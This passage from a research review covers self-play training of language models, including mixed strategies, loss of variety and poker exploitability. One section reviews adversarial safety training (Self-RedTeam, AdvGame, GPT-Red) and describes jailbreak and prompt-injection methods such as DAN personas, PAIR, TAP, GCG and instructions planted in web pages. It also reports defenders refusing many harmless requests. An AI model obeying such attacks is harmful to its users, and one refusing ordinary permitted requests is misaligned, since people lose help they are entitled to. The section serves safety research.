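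The studies that favour self-play don't directly contradict this. SCO-PAL and MARSHAL compared self-play with one fixed opponent at a time, not with a mixture. Patwa tested a pool of old versions in Big 2 and found no benefit, but the training budget was limited. Response oracles divide such a budget even further, because every new policy needs its own training. This may partly explain their poor results with neural networks in Hennes and colleagues' test and in Rudolph and colleagues' exploitability measurements.

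The measured benefit also depends on the opponent used for testing. Training against a pool of old versions mainly protects a model against forgetting, which a test against one unrelated program may not reveal. Training against scripted opponents teaches a model to recognise habits, which helps against other players with habits but not against an equilibrium player. Training against dedicated exploiters should help most against an opponent that searches for weaknesses, but these language-model studies did not test against one.

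## Mixed strategies and loss of variety in play

One of the easiest habits to exploit is making the same choice every time, but how much it costs depends on the game. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher chooses heads 70% of the time. An opponent that always chooses tails wins 70% of the rounds and loses 30%, so it gains

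$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 1=0.4$$

per round on average. If the matcher chooses heads with probability $p$, a best response earns $|2p-1|$, which is zero only when $p=1/2$. The only safe policy is therefore a mixed strategy, one that deliberately chooses at random with set probabilities. The right frequencies are not enough, because the order has to be unpredictable too. A player that strictly alternates heads and tails chooses each half the time, but it loses every round to an opponent that has noticed the pattern.

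Tic-tac-toe is different because the players move in turn and see the whole board. Every position has at least one move that is best even if the opponent knows it is coming, so a perfect player can give the same reply to a position every time and never lose. Predictability hurts only a player that makes mistakes, since an opponent can steer every game towards the same mistake.

Playing Kuhn poker well requires some randomness because the opponent's card is hidden. In equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the Jack a third of the time after a pass, and calls a bet with the Queen a third of the time. A second player that never varies its choice in either situation, such as a cautious one that never bluffs, gives up at least 2/9 of a chip per hand to a best response, however well it plays otherwise.

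### How training on rewards removes randomness

In equilibrium, all the moves that a player mixes earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse ones. Rewards therefore do not directly train a model to keep those moves in the right proportions.

Suppose two copies of a model play matching pennies and both choose heads half the time. In a batch of 20 rounds, the matcher might, by luck, win seven of its ten rounds with heads and four of its ten with tails. The update then makes heads a little more likely, say 52%. Against an opponent that still chooses evenly, heads and tails still win equally often on average, so nothing pushes the matcher back to 50%. The next batch may move it further from 50% or partly undo the change.

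The balance returns only if the opponent learns to exploit the bias. At 52% heads, always choosing tails gains the opponent just 0.04 per round, and it takes about 2,500 rounds to distinguish that gain clearly from luck. At 70%, about 20 rounds are enough. Small biases can therefore grow for some time before the opponent does much to correct them. The correction can overshoot and start the kind of cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors.

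A stronger effect can occur while the model still makes many mistakes. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied it in problems that have several correct answers and no opponent. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both correct, one update changes the ratio of their probabilities by an average of

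$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A\,K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the learning step, $A$ the advantage of a correct answer and $K$ the number of answers sampled. The more common answer appears more often in the sample, and each appearance makes it more likely still.

Lochab and colleagues trained a toy policy to choose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. In five runs that started the three correct outputs at equal probabilities, the policy always collapsed onto a single correct output, the same one in three runs and each of the other two once. When one correct output started with a higher probability than the other two, the policy always collapsed onto that one. Lost outputs are hard to recover because training rarely samples unlikely outputs. With 16 samples per update, an output with a probability of 1% appears in about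 15% of updates.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for a broad class of updates that have no penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward. None of these three studies involves self-play, where an opponent can exploit predictable play. But the same effect could occur early in self-play, when many games end on an illegal reply. Any legal move then does better than average, and training most strongly reinforces the legal move the model already plays most often.

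### Varied wording without varied moves

A model can write different reasoning each time and still end with the same move. Lochab and colleagues note that a model can remain uncertain about individual words while its final answers narrow to a few. In poker, an opponent sees only the move, so varied wording does not make the model harder to exploit.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a clear case of this. Foster tested six current models on matching pennies as their developers had released them, without self-play training on the game. In the basic version, the winner of a round earns twice a base prize and the loser earns the base prize, which is ordinary matching pennies with a fixed payment added. In two other versions, matching on one particular action pays the matcher four or eight times the base prize. Those versions are not zero-sum, but the matcher's equilibrium policy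 is still to choose each action half the time, because the other player's prizes haven't changed.

Foster gave Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, 72 prompts for the matcher's role in the versions with a larger prize. The prompts differed in the size of the base prize and in the letters and order of the actions. Gemma answered each prompt 40 times, with written reasoning and normal random sampling. It chose the large-prize action all 40 times for 65 of the 72 prompts.

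Combining results from different prompts can hide this predictability. In all 1,440 of its replies as the matcher in the basic version, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so each action made up exactly 50% of the total, which looked like perfect mixing. To see whether a model mixes its moves, a researcher has to repeat one fixed prompt many times.

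The models often failed to randomize even when their own reasoning called for it. In the sample of replies that Foster read, all those from Gemma and Qwen3.8 27B worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. One of Gemma's continued, "But since I have to pick one". The models also failed when Foster told them which probabilities to use. Whenever one option was supposed to be more likely, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it every time. When the models could see their earlier choices and had to choose two options equally often, five of the six came close to 50% but switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could usually predict the next choice by expecting a switch.

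A tool that returns a random number largely solved the problem of following given probabilities. Every model's average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, the models chose whether to use the tool. Haiku used it for almost every decision, but Gemma used it for only 7% of decisions in the versions with a larger prize.

Foster used half of a model's replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then tested that action on the other half to measure how much the opponent could gain. The table gives the gain as a percentage of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all versions, with 95% confidence intervals.

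| Model | Opponent's gain without the random-number tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
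| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

For comparison, in the zero-sum version a player that chose heads 70% of the time would concede 13% on this scale, and one that always chose heads would concede 33%. Nemotron's figure can exceed 33% because a correct guess has a much higher payoff in the other versions. The fitted opponent also has access to the exact prompt the model received. An opponent without access to the option order would gain less, especially in the basic version.

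Earlier work found similar weaknesses. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models struggled to give answers with the probabilities requested. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that stronger models randomized more when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium, but that even they stopped randomizing against weak opponents. Prompting can help without a tool. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has a model write a random string and use it to derive its choice, which made its rock-paper-scissors moves harder for a strong opponent to exploit.

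Self-play could in principle teach a model to mix its moves, because an opponent that is a copy of the model can exploit a bias in them. Foster's figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for SPIRAL or MARSHAL, but they do show that neither random word sampling nor knowledge of the theory is enough to make a model's moves unpredictable.

### Learning from a solver's moves

Three other studies trained models on games and then measured their variety or exploitability. None of them used competitive self-play.

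In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-8B ordinary tic-tac-toe and three larger variants. A search program supplied good moves for positions from random games. The team then tested each model on 200 positions per game, with eight replies per position. Replies with written reasoning varied less than direct replies in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three both kinds hardly varied. When models that had learned one move per position reasoned before moving, they almost always chose the same move in a given position, even when several were equally good.

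A better player uses fewer moves because it avoids the bad ones. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated how much variety was possible at each level of accuracy. If four of six legal moves are optimal, for example, a perfect player can still spread its choices evenly over those four. The models lost much more variety than their accuracy required, mostly early in training. Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety, and when combined with written reasoning, it also kept accuracy competitive.

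This narrowing doesn't make a model exploitable at tic-tac-toe, as long as the move it settles on is sound. It matters more if self-play follows, because a model can't learn from moves it never tries. SPAG, which begins with imitation, may have had this problem. In poker, training equally on every good move would not be enough to prevent exploitation, because the equilibrium probabilities are usually unequal.

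### Exploitability as the reward

Researchers can also reward a model directly for being hard to exploit. Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B tables of payoffs and had it write out the probabilities for both players' moves. If $A$ is the table of the first player's payoffs, and $p$ and $q$ are the two players' probabilities, the sum of their exploitabilities is

$$E=\max_i (Aq)_i-\min_j (p^{\top}A)_j.$$

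The reward is $1 - E/(2R)$, where $R$ is the range of payoffs. In matching pennies, if one player chooses heads 70% of the time and the other 50%, then $E=0.4$ and $R=2$, so the reward is $1-0.4/4=0.9$. Unlike a reward for winning, this reward penalizes predictable play even when the opponent doesn't exploit it.

The model trained on games with two or three moves per player. On new games with five moves each, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 2% before training and 61% for supervised fine-tuning on a solver's answers. The 37% is an average of three training runs, which succeeded 58%, 40% and 14% of the time. These figures count the best of four attempts. On first attempts alone, the average fell to 21%, below the 28% for a rule that always picks the single move with the best worst case. The standard for success is also lenient, since the 70% player in the example is right at the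 limit.

Nie and colleagues had one model propose both players' strategies to avoid the cancellation they had proved, which occurs when the software scores one reply as both players' move. If GRPO puts the two rewards for a reply $y$, $r$ and $-r$, in the same group, the group's average is zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ gives two updates that cancel exactly:

$$\frac{r}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=0.$$

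One update makes the text more likely by exactly as much as the other makes it less likely.

The results show that exploitability can serve as a training reward in small games where software can calculate it. They provide little evidence about how predictably a self-play model moves. Foster found that writing down good probabilities is different from following them, so the software would have to draw each move from the written probabilities.

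### Exact exploitability after preference training

Polasa, Kraiduang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in poker, in *Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization*. They trained SmallThinker, a compact language model, on data from a near-equilibrium teacher. They calculated a probability for each legal move directly from the model's scores, without sampling its replies, and then found exact best responses.

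The compared methods include GRPO, its relative GSPO, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The proposed method, SPOKE, penalizes moves that the teacher values poorly and adds a further penalty when the model's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The figures in the table are in chips per hand, averaged over both seats. The last row is calculated for a player that never bluffs, opens with a pass whatever its card, and puts in a second chip only with the King.

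| Player | Exploitability in Kuhn poker |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.458 |
| SmallThinker before training | 0.326 |
| DPO | 0.758 |
| GSPO | 0.501 |
| GRPO | 0.296 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.276 |
| SPOKE | 0.213 |
| Player that never bluffs | 0.167 |

SPOKE did best of the trained models and also had the lowest exploitability at Leduc poker, 1.081 compared with 1.767 before training. But even at Kuhn poker, it was easier to exploit than a player that follows one simple rule and never randomizes. The teacher's exploitability was about 0.001, so SPOKE had not learned most of the teacher's skill. The models trained on only six of Kuhn poker's twelve situations, which may explain part of the gap.

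Polasa and colleagues intended SPOKE's penalty for differing from the teacher to preserve the teacher's mixed strategies. They didn't test SPOKE without the penalty, and changing its weight had little effect on exploitability in Leduc poker, so the results don't show that the penalty made the model harder to exploit. DPO more than doubled exploitability, which shows that preference training can make a model easier to exploit. A self-play model has no such teacher, so its exploitability could be higher or lower than these figures.

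### Entropy bonuses and reference penalties

One remedy is an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its choices. Another is a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model before training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how closely the two are related. With average payoffs $V(a)$, a reference policy $\pi_0$ and a penalty of weight $\tau$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, the best policy is

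$$\pi^*(a)\propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{V(a)/\tau}.$$

If the reference policy gives all moves equal probability, the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus. Whether or not it does, every move that the reference policy might make keeps some probability, so the trained policy can't collapse onto a single move.

Regularization towards a reference policy also keeps some probability on bad moves. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the Jack and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling. With equal reference probabilities, the player calls 0.7% of the time at $\tau=0.2$ and 27% of the time at $\tau=1$. An entropy bonus also pulls the second player's bluffing rate away from the correct value of one third and towards one half.

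Studies of language models outside games have found similar drawbacks. In Lochab and colleagues' toy experiment, a larger entropy bonus moved more probability to incorrect outputs. In their mathematics tests, even the best weight for the bonus raised the average chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts by only 0.19 percentage points. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports that training with an entropy bonus broke down after about 70 steps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a reference penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems, and that it helps only if the original model is fairly capable. In a small test with several correct answers, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the standard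 bonuses and penalties either reduced accuracy or let the mix of correct answers drift from the original. The new penalty it proposes did better on both measures.

The evidence from self-play is more encouraging, including Rudolph and colleagues' results with entropy bonuses, but it comes from small networks that choose from a list of moves. Yu and colleagues' NashPG penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. A fixed reference can leave a player exploitable even after training settles, because the penalty keeps pulling it away from equilibrium. Periodic replacement gradually removes that pull. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, exploitability was highest when the penalty was either too weak to control the noise in training or so strong that it slowed progress. A weight of 0.2 worked well in both games.

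SPAG also replaces its reference model each round, but it ran for only three rounds, and its penalty applies to the words of an utterance. If a model reasons before it moves, a bonus or penalty on words might keep its reasoning varied while its moves become predictable. Applying the bonus or penalty to the moves would require sampling many replies to each prompt.

SPIRAL has no such penalty. Liu and colleagues report that 78% of games late in training contained expected-value calculations, but they don't report how often the model makes each move. In one sample, the model holds a Jack, works out that folding loses less than calling, and folds. This reasoning is sound when one move is better, but it gives no reason to mix two moves that earn the same. When two moves earned the same, Foster's models usually chose the option listed first. Researchers could check for such a habit in SPIRAL by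 dealing the model a Jack a few hundred times and counting its bets.

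## Attacks of a kind absent from training

A Taboo defender may face kinds of hint absent from its training. The closest evidence on how well it would handle them comes from safety training, where several groups have one language model attack another. The attacker tries to get the defender to answer a harmful request it should refuse. A message that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

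### A new attack and a new attack style

A new attack may still belong to a familiar style. Suppose a Taboo defender has practised only against quiz questions. A quiz question about an unfamiliar word is a new attack in a familiar style, and resisting it shows that the defender has not merely memorized messages. Resisting a story about a brother's holiday, which is a new style, would show that the defender can identify the attacker's goal even when the approach is unfamiliar.

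Most safety benchmarks use new attacks, but these may be of a kind that appeared in training. In self-play the attacker writes its own messages, so researchers can't tell which kinds of attack the training covered unless they collect the messages and sort them.

### Self-RedTeam

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. (The first author is not the Liu who led SPIRAL.) The attacker receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to mislead the defender while keeping its intent. The defender sees only the new version. A separate model, WildGuard, then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

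The defender gains or loses $h$ depending on how harmful its reply is, and $f$ depending on whether it refuses or answers appropriately. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

| Request, as judged | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | $h+f$ |
| Harmful | harmful answer | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | safe answer | $h+f$ |
| Harmless | refusal | $h-f$ |
| Harmless | harmful answer | $-h+f$ |

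The harmless requests keep the defender from winning every game by refusing everything.

### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, that a safe one earns at least 0, and that a bare refusal counts as safe. Let $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ be the defender's average reward, and suppose that the equilibrium defender $\pi_D^*$ answers some prompt unsafely. Let $\pi_A^0$ be an attacker that always sends this prompt and $\pi_D^0$ a defender that always refuses. Then

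$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_A^0,\pi_D^*)=-1\;<\;0\;\le\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^0).$$

The first inequality holds because the equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other attacker. But the defender could then gain by refusing everything, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, and then the theorem can fail for prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. Suppose the attacker sends only requests on which the defender can earn at most 0. The defender answers some other request with an excellent reply worth +1 half the time and an unsafe one worth −1 the other half. The defender's average reward on that request is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it, and the two strategies are still an equilibrium. For sampled replies, the proof guarantees only that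 the average reward on each prompt is not negative.

The assumption about refusals is the easiest to meet. In the reward table, every safe reply earns a positive reward and every harmful reply a negative one, provided that $f$ is smaller than $h$. If $f$ were larger, the defender would lose points for refusing a harmless request and gain points for a harmful answer to a request that WildGuard classified as harmless. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained without private reasoning, gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of disguised harmful requests, but it answered only 52.8% of harmless requests phrased to look suspicious, down from 98.4%.

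Training does not seem to reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The defender's success rate at avoiding harmful replies to its own attacker levelled off near 100%, but other attacks still worked. PAIR, which revises a single message after seeing the model's replies, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-14B and 18.5% against the 7B version. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, succeeded 66% and 80% of the time, respectively. Self-RedTeam's training games have only one attacking message, so the theorem does not cover multi-turn attacks. It also covers only attackers that keep the intent of the original request and follow the required format, which real attackers need not do.

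The last assumption is that the judge is right, and the theorem requires it to be right about every prompt. Liu and colleagues give good evidence that the gains don't come only from exploiting WildGuard's errors. Training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, gave slightly better results even when WildGuard scored them, and attack success rates also fell in tests with other judges. But judges disagree. Liu and colleagues report that training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on the DAN benchmark from 39.0% to 22.2%. When another group tested a released Self-RedTeam version of this model with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate was 36.3% both before and after training.

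### What self-play adds to fixed training data

The DAN benchmark tests little more than one style of attack. Its prompts, collected from real users, ask a model to take on a persona without restrictions. WildJailbreak is broader, but its disguised requests come from the same collection as the plain requests used in training. The table gives attack success rates on both benchmarks. The comparison models were trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of requests, without an attacker.

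| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Fixed requests | Self-RedTeam | DAN: before | Fixed requests | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play beat the fixed requests on WildJailbreak every time, though it used 50% more training examples. It made no difference on DAN. All these models also trained on ordinary helpful answers to preserve their general abilities. Without that training, self-play helped the three Qwen models on DAN, but Llama did worse with self-play. The 14B Qwen model's rate was 4.0% with self-play and 12.2% with fixed requests.

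The attacker's own habits may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 known styles. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used one style in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used none in more than 29.8%. They also calculated an effective number of styles,

$$2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

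where $p_i$ is the share of attacks in style $i$. It equals 5 if an attacker uses five styles equally often and 1 if it uses only one. The self-play attacker scored 4.6 and the attacker trained alone 1.9. Self-play clearly preserved more variety, but five styles still made up 99% of its attacks, so the defender had little or no practice against most of the other thirty.

### AdvGame

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and the defender as separate models, and their game, AdvGame, is not zero-sum. They want the defender to deflect a harmful request by offering safe information on a related subject, and to comply with a harmless one. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would win whenever the defender did badly, including when it produced gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting compliance with a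 harmful request or deflection of a harmless one. These invented scores out of ten show the difference for a harmful request:

| Defender's reply | Deflection | Compliance | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum game, an attacker earns as much reward for making the defender produce gibberish as for getting a harmful answer, and gibberish is probably easier to cause. AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score replies one at a time, the rewards during training looked better, but the attack success rate on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 4.7% to 14.1%.

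In a game that isn't zero-sum, an equilibrium strategy doesn't generally protect a player against other opponents. Here the defender has an advantage because it sees the message before it replies. For a given message and intent, the best reply doesn't depend on how often the attacker would send that message. But the attacker determines which messages the defender practises on during training, so the defender may still respond badly to kinds of message it hasn't met.

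Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on the same models. PAIR, TAP and GCG are adaptive attacks, meaning that a program adjusts them to the model under test. PAIR and TAP produce readable messages, while GCG searches for strings of characters that usually make no sense to a person.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
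| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame was far better against PAIR and TAP. Neither program was used in training, so the defender had not merely adapted to the attacker it trained against. But both produce fluent, disguised requests like those from AdvGame's attacker, so their styles may have been familiar to the defender.

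GCG is the clearest example of an unfamiliar attack style, because Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable attacks out of training. They penalize the attacker for straying from ordinary text, and they argue that a filter for improbable text can catch unreadable attacks. AdvGame still cut GCG's success rate by more than half on Qwen, so some of its protection carried over, although it did not keep its lead over Self-RedTeam.

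On Llama, AdvGame did very well on WildJailbreak but barely improved the result on DAN, a difference that an average over several benchmarks would hide. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of using written attacks, avoided this weakness on the closely related Llama-3-8B, bringing the DAN rate to zero. That model answered 68.0% of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, about as many as AdvGame's 69.9%, though it refused more often on a second test of harmless requests. Llama answered 98.8% of the first set before AdvGame training, so part of AdvGame's robustness comes from refusing more.

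### Shared or separate weights

Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks under one prompt can't be a safe defender under every prompt. They also expect the two roles to interfere with each other in a shared model. Liu and colleagues saw such interference in Self-RedTeam, where the Llama attacker refused to write 25.3% of its attacks, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role. Llama's defender still improved. The Qwen attackers refused to write at most 0.11% of their attacks.

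One reason for the attacker and defender to share weights is that one model needs about half the memory of two. Liu and colleagues also want the model to find and correct its own weaknesses instead of adapting to an outside attacker's usual attacks. This may not work, because an attacker that is a copy of the defender may miss the same weaknesses.

AdvGame's better results don't settle whether the attacker needs to be trained separately. Paulus and colleagues list a separately trained attacker among the choices their experiments showed to be critical, but they compared an attacker that kept learning with one that learned only the output format, and both had separate weights. With the second attacker, the WildJailbreak rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% and the DAN rate from 10.3% to 15.0%.

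The two methods also differ in the judge, the rewards, the learning rule and the compute. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four H200 processors, while AdvGame's runs had up to 48 hours on sixteen. One version of AdvGame kept the separate weights and new rewards but used a learning rule closer to Self-RedTeam's. On Qwen, this version's DAN rate was 31.7%, much closer to Self-RedTeam's 36.3% than to the full method's 10.3%, although it held up well against PAIR, at 15.0%. Measuring the effect of separate weights would require two runs that differ only in whether the weights are separate.

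### Giving the defender more varied practice

Giving the attacker and defender separate weights does not guarantee varied attacks either. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also trained separate models, and their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Their best Qwen2.5-7B defender failed against only 1.7% of attacks on the WildGuardTest benchmark but 24.0% on DAN, down from 39.3% before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain the gap. A bonus for varied wording didn't solve the problem, because the attacker could change its words without changing its strategy. The researchers propose rewarding new strategies directly.

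In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) widened the range of attacks by training an attacker against many defenders. The training focused mainly on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to turn the model against its user. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced several defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one, and an attack that worked on one often failed on another.

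In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from distant points in training, a check that SPIRAL lacks. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, which is good evidence that the attacker was not cycling.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, holding back several groups for testing: the stronger half of GPT-Red's own attacks, all attacks from certain sets of tasks, and all attacks involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every group, and up to 89% in one. This is the broadest of these tests, but the held-back attacks differ from the training data in strength or task and may still use the same styles. GPT-5.6 also did better than earlier OpenAI models on attacks written by people, which are more likely to include new styles. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red succeeded in under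 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how well it resists other attackers.

### What carries over to Taboo

The safety theorem fits Taboo better than it fits safety training. SPAG's software finds the winner by matching words, so the players have no judge to fool, although the software makes some odd rulings, as with "vaccination". A Taboo defender can also tie by dodging every question, which is its equivalent of refusing. By the same argument, an equilibrium defender would win at least as often as it lost against an attacker of any style. This guarantee may not apply to SPAG's actual defenders, since nobody has shown that they are near an equilibrium.

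Some of GPT-Red's training games closely resemble Taboo. In one, the defender must never reveal a PIN, a program checks whether it did, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. Attackers trained on Taboo should also settle on a few styles, because this tendency comes from rewarding whatever works and doesn't depend on the judge. Researchers could sort a SPAG attacker's messages by style, as Liu and colleagues did, and then test the defender on hints in styles that rarely or never appeared.

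The success rates themselves don't carry over from safety to Taboo. A safety defender can often recognize a harmful request by its subject, however the attacker disguises it. In Taboo, the attacker's messages don't contain the dangerous word and their subject may be ordinary, so the defender has fewer clues when the attacker's style is new.

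## Better reasoning scores and robust play are different results

The evidence for SPAG, SPIRAL and MARSHAL comes mainly from questions in mathematics, science and logic, not from games. All three projects report that self-play raised their models' scores on such questions. Their own control experiments give reasons to doubt that a model that reasons better is also harder to exploit at a game, or that a model that plays soundly must have learned to reason.

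### Benchmark gains in SPAG and SPIRAL

In SPAG, Cheng and colleagues raised LLaMA-2-7B's mean score on reasoning benchmarks from 49.17 to 52.58. As a control, they trained the model on ordinary instruction data without games, which raised the score to 50.82 at best. Instruction data alone produced almost half as large a gain, which matters because SPAG mixes such data into its self-play training.

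SPIRAL's gains are larger. Liu and colleagues used eight benchmarks: six in mathematics, one of graduate-level science questions and one that covers many subjects. The table compares training by self-play on three games with training to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before training | Imitation of game records | SPIRAL self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
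| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Base held up when Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and imitating 52,000 games did no better than imitating 25,000. But the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 1.4 points. Self-play seems to give base models much of what ordinary reasoning training would. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mean score to 46.0, slightly higher than self-play did. Self-play after that training raised the mean to 48.1, so it added something the mathematics training had not.

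A base model can score low partly because of how it answers rather than what it can work out. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, Qwen3-4B-Base without further training scored 73.4% in SPIRAL's tests but 63.2% in GameSmith's (Li and colleagues). The weights were the same, so the ten-point difference came from the test settings alone, and it is about as large as SPIRAL's average gain.

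Written reasoning also strongly affects mathematics scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages for each seat, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its score fell from 35% to 12%.

Liu and colleagues argue that habits learned in games carry over to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in 290 poker games, most of which the trained model had won, and in 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, the trained model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they would look much the same if training had made the model write more methodically everywhere.

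### MARSHAL's models in teams

Yuan and colleagues tested their models alone and in systems where several copies work on one question. In MAD, copies argue for and against an answer before a judge, while in AutoGen they cooperate. The generalist, which trained on all three games, raised the average over seven benchmarks from 72.45 to 75.96 in MAD and from 79.14 to 82.15 in AutoGen. A SPIRAL model tested for comparison reached 73.41 in MAD and 80.05 in AutoGen. The SPIRAL model scored higher than the generalist when each worked alone, with 63.75 against 62.79. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored 60.74 alone.

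The largest single gain, ten percentage points on the AIME mathematics contest, equals three more correct answers out of 30. The averages are more reliable. A larger model with eight billion parameters improved by similar amounts, 2.6 points in MAD and 3.9 in AutoGen.

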